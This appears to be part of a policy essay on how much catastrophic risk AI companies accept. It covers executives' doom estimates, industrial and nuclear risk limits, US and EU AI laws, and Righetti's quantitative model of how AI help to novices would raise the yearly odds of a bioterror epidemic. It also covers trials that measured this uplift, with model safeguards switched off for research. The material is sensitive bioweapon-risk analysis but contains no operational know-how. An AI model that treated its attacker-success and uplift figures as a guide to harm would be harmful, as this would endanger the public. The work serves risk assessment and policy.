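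Anthropic had answered a similar accusation in September, when one of its researchers, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". A spokesperson said the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about "unprecedented risks", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Both statements could be true and the risk could still be too high, because better safeguards than competitors have do not necessarily make the remaining risk small.

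### What leaders' own estimates show

Critics often quote the companies' own leaders. In July 2023, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Fortune (2023) that the risk of AI going wrong was "maybe 10% or 20%". On 17 September 2025, he put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25% and "really, really well" at 75%, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, has put the chance of doom as high as 20%, and said in July 2025 that even if AI turned out badly, he would at least like to be alive to see it. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2025 that he was optimistic but that the underlying risk was "actually pretty high".

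In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly backed Coxon. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has refused to give even a range. On 30 July 2026, he called the odds of AI wiping out humanity "very low", according to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026).

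Amodei's 25% was an estimate of the chance that AI as a whole ends in catastrophe, whoever builds it, so it doesn't show how much risk Anthropic tolerates. A company's tolerance concerns how much its own decisions change the risk. Suppose a chief executive thinks the chance of catastrophe is 25% if the company carries on and 24.9% if it closes. By that estimate, the company accepts 0.1 percentage points of added risk. If the executive thinks the chance would be 27% without the company, carrying on looks like a way to reduce the risk by two points.

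Amodei (2026) holds a view of the second kind, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic's founders thought the company could lower the overall risk, partly because rivals would copy its safety practices. Collman and colleagues reply that Anthropic has never published an estimate of the risk it causes and the risk it prevents. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether 25% is slightly above or below what the risk would be if Anthropic did not exist.

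The figures are also hard to compare with a stated tolerance. Amodei gave no time period, and a 25% risk is about 2.8% a year if spread evenly over ten years, but about 0.6% over fifty. Speakers also mean different things by doom. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that some mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Most of the estimated danger may also come from future systems, in which case the figure is little guide to the thresholds that companies apply now. Hubinger was also giving a personal view, not company policy.

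The estimates may not be worth much as forecasts either. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who has put the risk at 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess". *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) argues that a percentage makes a guess sound scientific, as if the speaker had data that nobody else has.

A leader who puts the danger at a figure like 25% cannot defend the company by calling the danger negligible, and has to argue either that the company reduces it or that the benefits justify the danger the company adds. Outsiders can reasonably ask for the calculation behind either argument, even if the figure is a wild guess. A bus driver who thinks there is a one in four chance that the brakes will fail is reckless to set off with passengers, even if the brakes turn out to be fine.

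Leaders' estimates are also more informative about the leading companies as a group than about any one of them. If a halt by all of them would cut the risk from 25% to 5%, then together they accept 20 percentage points of risk, even if each adds very little. The actual drop depends on how many other developers, including those in China, would take their place.

A low estimate of the risk doesn't imply a low tolerance for it. An executive who thinks the risk is one in a million might still be willing to accept 1%. In September 2026, Altman told Fortune that no gamble with humanity was acceptable and that he would pause or stop development if necessary (Shontell, 2026, *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*). Taken literally, this is a tolerance of zero, which is inconsistent with continuing development while the odds are "very low" but not zero.

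### How regulators set limits in other industries

Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. No regulator would allow those aircraft to fly. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the loosest limit that Koessler and colleagues found is one in a million a year. Righetti estimates a far higher risk, 1% a year, for one AI-assisted bioterrorism scenario.

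Aviation regulators based their limit of one in a billion per flight-hour on accident records. Serious accidents had happened about once in a million flight-hours, and system faults had caused about a tenth of them. Regulators decided that new designs should do no worse, which gave a limit of one in ten million for all system failures together. They assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible failures that could destroy it and divided the limit equally among them, so one in a billion is the allowance for each type of failure, not for the whole aircraft.

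The British nuclear limits for the public, one in 10,000 and one in a million a year, came from comparing nuclear power with risks that people already lived with. A public inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B nuclear power station recommended that the Health and Safety Executive, the national safety regulator, publish guidance on tolerable risk. The regulator did so in 1988 and revised the guidance in 1992 after public comment. It set the limit for workers at one in 1,000 a year, roughly the risk in the most dangerous ordinary jobs. It set the limit for the public ten times lower, close to the average person's risk of dying in a road accident. It chose one in a million because people treat that level of risk as trivial in daily life.

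Between the two public limits, an operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adopting any further safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. A company that meets the upper limit is therefore not entitled to stop improving. Koessler and colleagues note that many industries have copied this arrangement, though critics find it vague and think it can discourage innovation.

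US nuclear regulators instead expressed their safety goal as a ratio. Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the average nearby resident's risk of being killed promptly in an accident. The regulators also consulted the public when setting their goals.

Limits for large accidents often tighten faster than the number of deaths rises. The Dutch guide value for hazardous sites is one in 100,000 a year for accidents that kill at least ten people, one in ten million for 100 deaths, and one in a billion for 1,000. Each tenfold increase in deaths makes the limit a hundred times stricter, when ten times stricter would be enough to keep expected deaths the same. The rule reflects a judgement that one accident that kills 1,000 people is worse than 100 accidents that kill ten each.

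This history weakens the argument that AI's record is too short to set a limit. Aviation's method needs a record of accidents, but a government could decide how much AI may add to an ordinary person's risk of death by comparing that added risk with the risks from roads or disease, as the British and American nuclear regulators did. The short record would still make it hard to check whether a model meets the limit.

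### Replies to the critics

Amodei argues that AI will bring enormous gains in medicine, science and the reduction of poverty, so people would also die if its development stopped. These benefits can justify a fairly high risk of a limited disaster, but only a small risk of extinction. Suppose AI would save a million lives a year, and a one-year delay would forgo those lives but make AI safer. Counting only the eight billion people alive today, the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the probability of human extinction by more than about 0.0125 percentage points, which is one million divided by eight billion. If the worst plausible catastrophe would kill ten million people, the delay would have to reduce its probability by more than ten percentage points.

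Critics can accept this arithmetic and still argue that a company should not do it. British regulators also took the benefits of nuclear power into account, but they did not own the power stations.

Amodei also rejects the idea that AI has a fixed probability of disaster, like a roll of "grim cosmic dice". He thinks the risk depends on safeguards, training and the willingness to hold a model back, and that the right choices can make it very small. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. His view is a good reason not to treat his 25% as a measurement, but it strengthens the argument for outside control, because the public has a strong interest in developers' choices if those choices determine the risk. A standard of "very small" also leaves Anthropic to decide how much risk is acceptable.

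If one company holds back, the total risk may not fall, because others may keep going. That would be a reason to set a limit that binds every developer, and a reason for a careful company to want one.

It is also unclear how a limit written for one site would apply to a technology used worldwide. A nuclear plant mainly endangers people in the surrounding region, but a widely available model could endanger everyone. If a regulator extended the Dutch rule to accidents that kill a million people, the limit would be a one-in-a-quadrillion chance per year. No developer could show that its risk is that low, and natural pandemics that kill a million people are far more likely than that.

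Limits on individual risk transfer more easily, but they can give a very different answer. Suppose a model adds a 0.1% yearly chance of a catastrophe that would kill 1% of the world's population. The average person's yearly risk of dying from it is one in 100,000, which falls between the two British limits. An operator imposing that risk could continue if it kept reducing the risk as far as practicable. Yet the same catastrophe would kill about 80 million people at once, which would be intolerable under any rule about large accidents. A regulator would have to choose between these ways of measuring risk before setting a limit.

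### What the law requires

Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set risk limits, and the experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues strongly opposed letting companies set thresholds on their own. The main laws on frontier AI still leave much of that choice to companies.

| Law | Severity | Wording on likelihood | Numerical limit on probability |
|---|---|---|---|
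| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | "Systemic risk", without a number of deaths | Measures must take severity and probability into account | None |
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident | "Foreseeable and material risk" | None |
| New York, RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025 | At least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | "Unreasonable risk" | None |

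The EU Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risk, because regulators can measure computing power much more easily than danger. But under the Code of Practice, which companies may sign to help show that they comply with the Act, each provider is expected to define and justify its own criteria for acceptable risk. A provider must set measurable tiers based on model capabilities and may add estimates of risk. It should go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable by those criteria.

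A provider can therefore follow the Code with capability thresholds alone, much as it could keep the Seoul commitments. But under the Code it owes an explanation to the EU's AI Office, which can question it. If the office repeatedly rejected explanations that ignored probability, companies might have to estimate it even though the Code sets no limit.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law defines how bad a catastrophe must be but not how likely. It covers "material" risks, which could mean one in a hundred or one in a million. A developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The fine makes published promises more credible, but it also gives companies a reason to avoid precise ones. A developer that published a limit of 0.01% a year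 could be fined for exceeding it, but a violation would be much harder to prove if the developer had promised only to keep risk "acceptable".

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the reasoning behind SB 53. Officials risk locking in poor rules if they regulate too early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. The law therefore relies on companies, which have much of the expertise, to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. California must still decide, among other things, how detailed the frameworks should be, which could affect whether a company can continue to describe acceptable risk only in words.

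New York and Illinois have adopted similar approaches. New York's RAISE Act originally barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This would have let a court decide that a company had accepted too much risk, though with no numerical limit to apply. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

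### The US proposals of late 2026

In November 2026, Amodei proposed federal legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier of AI. The government could block risky training, and developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. These measures would take some decisions away from companies. None of the five sets a maximum probability of catastrophe, though a regulator that had such a limit could compare risk assessments with it.

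A confidential bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress became public in October. It would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes the bill as a variation on the proposed Frontier Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He doubts that it would have been clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. Requiring officials to prove imminent danger also exposes the public to risks that nobody can measure well. If nobody can tell whether a model's yearly risk is 0.01% or 1%, the company may release the model.

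Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed banning superintelligence. A ban would set the tolerance for risk from the systems it covers at zero and remove the need to estimate a probability, but it would leave open how much risk is acceptable from less powerful models.

Another Senate proposal would have the government set hazard levels for AI. This comes closest to what the critics want, because public officials would decide where extra protection begins. If the levels described capabilities, officials would choose the threshold *T*, but its wording, like that of the companies' own thresholds, would not specify a probability.

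## What probability a threshold of "uplift to novices" accepts

Even if public officials set the thresholds, someone would still have to estimate the chance of catastrophe those thresholds allow. Researchers have tried to do this for one kind of threshold, help to novices with biological weapons, and Righetti built the most detailed model. He estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to about 1% if AI enabled another ten in every hundred science graduates to produce a virus about as difficult to make as influenza and also helped them plan an attack.

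The estimate covers only epidemics started by lone attackers. A "lone" attacker can be a group of up to five people, as long as no state or terrorist organisation directs them. An epidemic means more than 10,000 deaths within three years from a disease that spreads between people. The model leaves out accidents, larger groups, states, and weapons such as anthrax that don't cause epidemics. Righetti chose lone attackers partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, so AI could make the most difference to them.

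### The inputs

The model sorts people into three groups, because someone with a biology doctorate is much more likely to succeed than someone without a science degree. Where the table has two figures, the second is Righetti's estimate assuming AI has reached his threshold.

| Input | Laboratory biologists with PhDs | Science graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number with the necessary money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
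| Share who could make the virus in a laboratory | 20%, then 40% | 1%, then 11% | 0.1%, then 1% |
| Share of those who could also overcome the practical obstacles | About 65% | About 26% | About 26% |
| Number per million who would try in a given year | 0.3 | 0.03, then 0.06 | 0.01, then 0.02 |

The last two inputs are the same for every group. An attack has a 20% chance of starting an epidemic, and an epidemic kills 2.5 million people on average.

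The number of people is the easiest input to estimate. Righetti starts from US degree statistics, adjusts for age and wealth, and scales the result up to the world's population. The "science graduates" category includes people with bachelor's degrees in technology, engineering and mathematics. These graduates outnumber the biologists by more than a hundred to one, so even a small improvement in their abilities creates many new potential attackers.

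The experts he interviewed disagreed strongly about how many people could do the laboratory work. Some thought that even a biologist with a PhD would struggle outside their own speciality, while others thought most novices could succeed with online resources. He also estimates that of the would-be attackers who put in a month's work, about a third would still be working after three months and only 8% after a year. Most of the graduates who could succeed today would need at least six months, so AI would have to help people who currently give up early.

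The figures in the row on practical obstacles are evidently success rates, although Righetti's summary tables label them as the share who "would still be caught or stopped". If that label were right, trained biologists would be stopped more than twice as often as novices. His detailed chapter presents the figures as success rates. It also counts 33,000 biologists who could make the virus and 22,000 who could carry out the whole attack, which fits a success rate of about two-thirds. For graduates, his text mentions 50% and his tables give 26% or 33%. The calculations below use 26%.

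He based these rates partly on the records of other crimes. In one database, 10 of 48 people who sought biological weapons obtained one. In a study of 23 elaborate heists, 18 succeeded. He then adjusted the rates upwards, because people who can do difficult laboratory work are probably also better than average at planning.

Willingness to attack is much harder to estimate. The figure for graduates implies that about one in 33 million would try in a given year. For comparison, Righetti counts about 32 publicly known plots by Americans to assassinate a US president in 400 million person-years, or about one per 12.5 million. He sets the biologists' rate at ten times the graduates' because biologists are more likely to think of such an attack and to expect it to work.

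For the number of deaths, he uses the history of natural epidemics. His range runs from 100,000 deaths to 10 million.

### From the inputs to a yearly probability

Before AI reaches the threshold, 1% of the 20 million graduates could make the virus, and 26% of those, or 52,000 people, could also overcome the practical obstacles. If 0.03 per million of them try each year, a capable attack happens about once every 640 years. One attack in five starts an epidemic, so the yearly chance of an epidemic is 0.03%.

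The same calculation gives 0.12% for the biologists and 0.01% for other people. The total is about 0.16%, so on these figures, people who already have the training account for about three-quarters of today's risk.

Righetti defines his threshold by the results of two hypothetical studies. In the first, 100 science graduates spend three months trying to produce a virus about as complex as influenza. One group has the best current AI models with their refusals removed, and the other has only the internet and AI models from around 2023. The models reach the threshold if the first group's success rate is ten percentage points higher. In the second study, graduates spend two weeks planning an attack with AI, and the threshold result is an average score of seven out of nine from a panel appointed by the US national security community. Teams with only the internet averaged 3.5 in a 2023 study.

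A single laboratory trial of this size could easily miss the effect. If each group had 50 people, ten percentage points would mean about five extra successes. Righetti therefore assumes that another team has repeated the study and found the same result.

He then changes more inputs than the laboratory trial would measure. He assumes that AI good enough to help graduates would also help biologists and people without science degrees, and that more people would try if they expected to succeed. Making his changes one at a time shows how much each adds:

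| Change | Yearly chance of an epidemic after the change |
|---|---|
| None | 0.16% |
| Graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| Biologists' success rises from 20% to 40% | 0.59% |
| Other people's success rises from 0.1% to 1% | 0.68% |
| Graduates and other people become twice as willing to try | 1.13% |

The result that defines the threshold accounts for only about a third of the increase. Nearly half comes from the assumption about willingness, which would have added only 0.04 percentage points if nobody's abilities had improved. It adds more here because it applies to a far larger number of capable people. Righetti found the same pattern when he varied the inputs for graduates. Raising their laboratory success to 10% left expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising their willingness to one per million left them below 33,000. Raising both took expected deaths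 above 100,000.

The help with planning doesn't change any of the inputs. Righetti assumes that it raises the chance of overcoming the practical obstacles, that the people who now reach that stage are less exceptional than before, and that these two effects roughly cancel out.

His published probabilities, 0.15% and 1.05%, differ slightly from the totals above because they are medians from 100,000 simulations, each with inputs drawn from a range. The middle 90% of the simulated annual probabilities run from 0.02% to 1.4% before AI reaches the threshold, and from 0.15% to about 13% afterwards.

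The number of people capable of an attack rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. Expected deaths rise only sevenfold, from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that are less likely to attempt an attack. Righetti puts the cost of the 12,000 extra deaths at about $100 billion a year, using the US government's value of about $8.75 million per life.

These medians probably understate the risk. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that the yearly risk is 0.5%, and a 10% chance that it is 10%. Their median estimate is 0.5%, but the probability they should give is the average, 1.45%. Righetti's results also have a long tail of very bad possibilities. If they roughly follow a lognormal distribution, the skewed curve he uses for many of his inputs, the average yearly probability rises from about 0.35% to 2.6%. Average expected deaths then rise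 by about 50,000 a year, four times the published figure.

He also considered AI that could help find more dangerous viruses. This raises the yearly probability only slightly, to 1.3%, but raises expected deaths to 52,000 a year, because each epidemic would kill more people.

### What other forecasters expect

Righetti asked six specialists and five "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting events, to review his model and give their own estimates. Their median estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, and their estimate of expected deaths from 2,000 to 8,000 a year. They had read a draft of his reasoning before answering, which may have brought their estimates closer to his.

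The specialists expected AI to create fewer capable attackers than Righetti expected, with a median estimate of 350,000. One doubted that AI could solve a lone attacker's technical problems at all, while another thought its effect might be stronger than others believed. A third thought it too speculative to assume that AI would make people more willing to attack. Without that assumption, Righetti's inputs give about 0.7%, close to the specialists' median.

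The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger survey for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), asking 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters about the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. The participants had not seen Righetti's estimates, though he used their answers when he built his model.

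The median expert put the chance at 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a written test about solving laboratory problems. Most participants didn't expect AI to match such a team until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

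The survey sets a higher bar for severity than Righetti's model, but this makes little difference, since about 95% of the epidemics in his model would kill more than 100,000 people. He suggests that his baseline is lower partly because he leaves out laboratory accidents.

The experts also thought that safeguards could remove most of the added risk. In the scenario where half of non-experts could make the virus, the median estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if AI companies kept their models' files private and guarded against jailbreaks, and suppliers of synthetic DNA had to screen their customers and orders. AI companies would not be responsible for all of this reduction, because the law would have to require the screening, which would also stop some attackers who never used AI.

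A later survey found a weaker link between novices' laboratory skills and the risk of an epidemic. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes what 77 forecasters expected from a trial run by the nonprofit Active Site. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Of those who could use mid-2025 AI models, 5.2% completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The difference was not statistically significant.

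After seeing these results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a major outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. The survey defined a major outbreak as a human-caused one, accidental or deliberate, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The forecasters also gave estimates for hypothetical results of a future trial. Their median was 0.7% if 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, and 1.3% if half of the AI group succeeded.

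For these forecasters, a 20-point improvement in novices' success adds about 0.4 percentage points to the yearly risk. In Righetti's scenario, a ten-point improvement comes with an increase of 0.9 percentage points, but most of the difference is due to his other changes. The improvement in graduates' laboratory success adds only 0.3 points by itself, close to the forecasters' rate of 0.2 for every ten points. The trial's tasks were also easier than making a complete virus.

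In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt considers models that can significantly help amateurs and that anyone can download and run. He thinks releasing such models would kill around 100,000 more people a year in expectation than if there were only closed models with good safeguards. This is eight times Righetti's published increase, but only about twice the average estimated above. The average is the fairer comparison because Greenblatt's figure is also an expectation.

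Greenblatt's estimate is an informal judgement, and he doesn't treat it as decisive because he worries more about AI systems escaping human control. He thinks open models could reduce that danger by helping safety researchers and making the public more aware of AI.

### The tolerance these estimates imply

Suppose a company sets its threshold exactly at the level of Righetti's scenario, and no other company has released a model at that level. If a catastrophe means an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people, then *r(T)*, in the earlier notation, is 1.05% minus 0.15%, or 0.9 percentage points.

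If the company releases a model just below the threshold without extra safeguards, it accepts almost this much risk, or about one extra epidemic every 110 years. If its next model reaches the threshold and safeguards remove 90% of the added risk, the company accepts 0.09 percentage points, or one extra epidemic every 1,100 years. If there is also a 10% chance that its tests fail to detect that the model has reached the threshold, the accepted risk rises to 0.17 percentage points.

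The table applies the same steps to the other estimates. All figures are percentage points of yearly probability.

| Estimate | Assumed effect of AI | Just below the threshold | At the threshold, safeguards remove 90% | Same, with a 10% chance of a missed crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | Ten points more graduates can make the virus, plus help with planning | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| His reviewers | Same | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
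| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Half of non-experts can make influenza virus | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| Parry and colleagues, forecasters | 25% of novices with AI complete the core tasks, against 5% without | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

The estimates in each column differ by at most a factor of about 2.5, but they assume quite different capabilities. They also share people and evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement among four separate studies would be. Righetti's own range for the increase is 0.1 to 10 percentage points. On that range, a company whose safeguards removed 90% of the risk could be accepting an increase of 0.01 to 1 percentage points.

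The 90% figure is only an illustration. In the survey, safeguards and DNA screening together removed about 90% of the added risk, so a company's safeguards alone might remove less.

The columns with safeguards may not apply to a company that publishes its model's files, because users can remove the safeguards. If each epidemic killed 2.5 million people, Greenblatt's 100,000 deaths a year would correspond to an extra epidemic probability of about 4% a year, far above any figure in the table.

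### How this compares with industrial limits

The loosest limit that Koessler and colleagues found for accidents that kill 1,000 people is one in a million a year. The 0.9% from an AI model just below Righetti's threshold is 9,000 times that limit, and the 0.09% from a model with safeguards is 900 times it. The epidemics Righetti models would also kill far more than 1,000 people.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to AI, because the industrial limits cover only one site or activity. A thousand sites that each just met the limit would together have a 0.1% yearly chance of such an accident, about the same as the model with safeguards. But the sites would cause an average of one death a year, compared with about 2,250 for the model, assuming 2.5 million deaths per epidemic.

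Limits on individual risk are much easier for AI to meet. An extra 0.9% annual chance of an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people means 22,500 expected deaths a year. Spread across eight billion people, this adds about three in a million to the average person's yearly risk of death. That is slightly above the level that British nuclear regulators treat as broadly acceptable, and well below the level they treat as unacceptable. With the safeguards, the added risk falls to about 0.3 in a million, within the broadly acceptable range.

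At a risk of three in a million, the British rules would still require any safety measure whose cost was not grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Removing 90% of the risk would prevent about 20,000 expected deaths a year, worth about $177 billion at the US value per life. Few safeguards on a single model would cost close to that much.

The added risk can also be compared with that of natural pandemics. In his instructions to reviewers, Righetti put the yearly chance of a pandemic that kills about 100,000 people at one in twenty. An extra 0.9 percentage points would add nearly a fifth to that. He thinks a danger on this scale calls for targeted safeguards, which he compares to requiring seatbelts instead of banning cars.

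The case for using the stricter limits on large accidents is that an epidemic can overwhelm the hospitals and governments that would normally respond.

### How far the figures apply to real thresholds

No company uses Righetti's threshold, and neither Anthropic's "significantly help" nor OpenAI's "meaningful counterfactual assistance" specifies a ten-point increase in success. If Righetti's other inputs stay at their starting values, each extra percentage point of graduates who can make the virus adds about 0.03 percentage points to the yearly probability of an epidemic. The implied yearly risk would be 0.03% if "significantly help" meant one extra graduate in a hundred, and about 1.6% if it meant half of all graduates.

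The companies' thresholds also cover harms that Righetti's estimate leaves out. Both include chemical weapons, and neither is limited to lone attackers or diseases that spread between people. Because a model that met these thresholds could add those risks, Righetti suggests reading his figure as closer to a lower bound on the total biological risk.

But companies may apply safeguards long before a model reaches his threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI had both done so as a precaution by the summer of 2025. Active Site's trial used models from around the same time, some with their biological safeguards removed, and found no measurable benefit to novices. That result is hard to reconcile with a ten-point gain, at least on the tasks in the trial. So the models that the two companies released without these safeguards before then probably added much less than 0.9% a year. A company that waited for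 clear proof that novices could succeed would accept far more risk.

OpenAI's definition of "severe harm", which includes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, describes how bad an outcome is. Righetti argues that his scenario meets this definition, but he relies on the scenario's expected losses of $100 billion a year, which also depend on how likely the outcome is. A one-in-a-billion chance of an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people is still a chance of severe harm, although it amounts to only 0.0025 expected deaths.

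Every epidemic in his model kills more than 10,000 people, so each would count as severe harm under OpenAI's definition. The 0.9% is therefore an estimate of how much an unprotected AI model at his threshold would add to the yearly probability of severe harm, counting only lone attackers. OpenAI's framework doesn't specify whether reducing that increase to 0.09% would "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

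## How far the biological estimates can be trusted

Righetti's central estimate of a 1% yearly risk has a 90% range from 0.15% to 13%, or from one epidemic every 670 years to one every eight years.

His model could be wrong about how much danger follows when more novices can make a virus. That would change *r(T)*, the risk a company accepts from models just below its threshold. A company's tests could also be wrong about how much its AI helps novices, which would change *m*, the chance of missing a dangerous model.

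### Which inputs make the range so wide

In Righetti's model, AI at his threshold adds 0.97 percentage points to the yearly risk when every input is at its central value. The table shows the results of moving one input at a time to each end of its 90% range. Where his ranges differ between groups of people, or cover only one group, the calculation uses a single range.

| Input | Range | Increase in yearly risk |
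|---|---|---|
| How many people would try | A tenth of the central rates to ten times them | 0.1 to 9.7 points |
| Chance that graduates and other people overcome the practical obstacles | 10% to 70% | 0.45 to 2.4 points |
| Number of people with the necessary money | For graduates, 10 million to 40 million | 0.46 to 2 points |
| Chance that an attack starts an epidemic | 10% to 40% | 0.5 to 1.9 points |
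| Share of graduates who could make the virus without the new AI | 0.1% to 4% | 0.94 to 1.06 points |

The risk depends far more on how many people would attempt an attack than on anything else. Suppose a company's safeguards remove 90% of the added risk. If ten times as many people would attempt an attack as in Righetti's central figures, the company accepts almost one percentage point of risk a year, or about one extra epidemic a century. If a tenth as many would, the same threshold and safeguards leave it accepting about 0.01 points a year, or about one extra epidemic every 10,000 years.

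There is little evidence to choose between these figures. Righetti counts about eight public incidents in the US this century involving the poison ricin, roughly one every three years. Some specialists told him that more than ten people a year really intend to use it, over thirty times as many. Terrorism also comes in waves. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 during the 2010s.

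The fairly narrow range for how often an attack would spread understates the uncertainty about whether any known virus design could cause an epidemic. Righetti's figure of 20% combines a 40% chance that such designs exist, a 50% chance that the attacker picks a suitable one, and an 80% chance that it then takes off. If such designs exist, the chance per attack is about 40% and the yearly risk at the threshold is about 2%, but if they don't, the risk from known viruses is close to zero. The 1% estimate of yearly risk is an average of these two cases, so it is too low in the first and too high in the second.

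The experts disagree about what share of graduates could already make a virus, but this hardly affects *r(T)*, because the threshold sets the increase at ten percentage points regardless of the starting share.

### The trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI gives beginners practical laboratory skills. Righetti was one of the trial's two senior authors. Between June and August 2025, Active Site invited 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little biology experience, to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It randomly assigned 77 to use AI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

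The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. The programs that normally screen for dangerous requests were off. GPT-5 became available with about two weeks left in the study.

Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The assessors did not know which group had submitted each sample.

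Only four of the 77 people with AI and five of the 76 without it completed all three core tasks. A 95% confidence interval for the difference in completion rates runs from about ten percentage points lower with AI to about seven points higher.

This interval excludes the ten-point gain at Righetti's threshold but includes a gain of five points. In his model, if five more graduates in every hundred could make the virus, the yearly risk would rise by about 0.16 percentage points, doubling today's figure. The trial therefore doesn't show that the added risk was negligible, even for the AI models it used.

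Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculate that, because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, meaning a rise in the success rate from about 7% to 12%.

The secondary results favour AI slightly. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of conventional statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner, and it was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.6.

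If AI multiplied graduates' success in Righetti's model by 2.6, the top of that range, the share who could make the virus would rise from 1% to 2.6%. That would add only about 0.05 percentage points to the yearly risk. The trial's implications for risk therefore depend partly on whether its result carries over as a ratio or as a difference in percentage points.

The trial could overstate or understate how much AI would help a real attacker. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, and some of their tasks were simpler than the real ones. But they had only eight weeks, could not study between sessions, and may not have used AI well. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the AI to analyse.

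### Why later models could do better

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI, reports that AI companies released four new frontier models during the trial. A null result for mid-2025 models is therefore only weak evidence about late-2026 models.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, give a more specific reason to expect improvement. They reexamined the AI conversations and laboratory notebooks from the DNA task. The notebooks showed that only 29 people in the AI group had used the right materials and method in their last attempt. Twelve people succeeded, so the success rate for the hands-on work could be as high as 41%. The original analysis had counted 56 people as having chosen the right materials, which made a lack of hands-on skill look like the main obstacle.

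The AI models had often given wrong advice about these choices. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may have been better at laboratory work. The estimate also covers only one of the three core tasks.

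AI has already made a large difference to novices' work on computer-based biology tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The AI models often did better alone than with a novice using them, which suggests that the novices did not get the most out of them. Most of the models came from the same period as those in the laboratory trial, so the two results probably differ more because of the tasks than because of the models.

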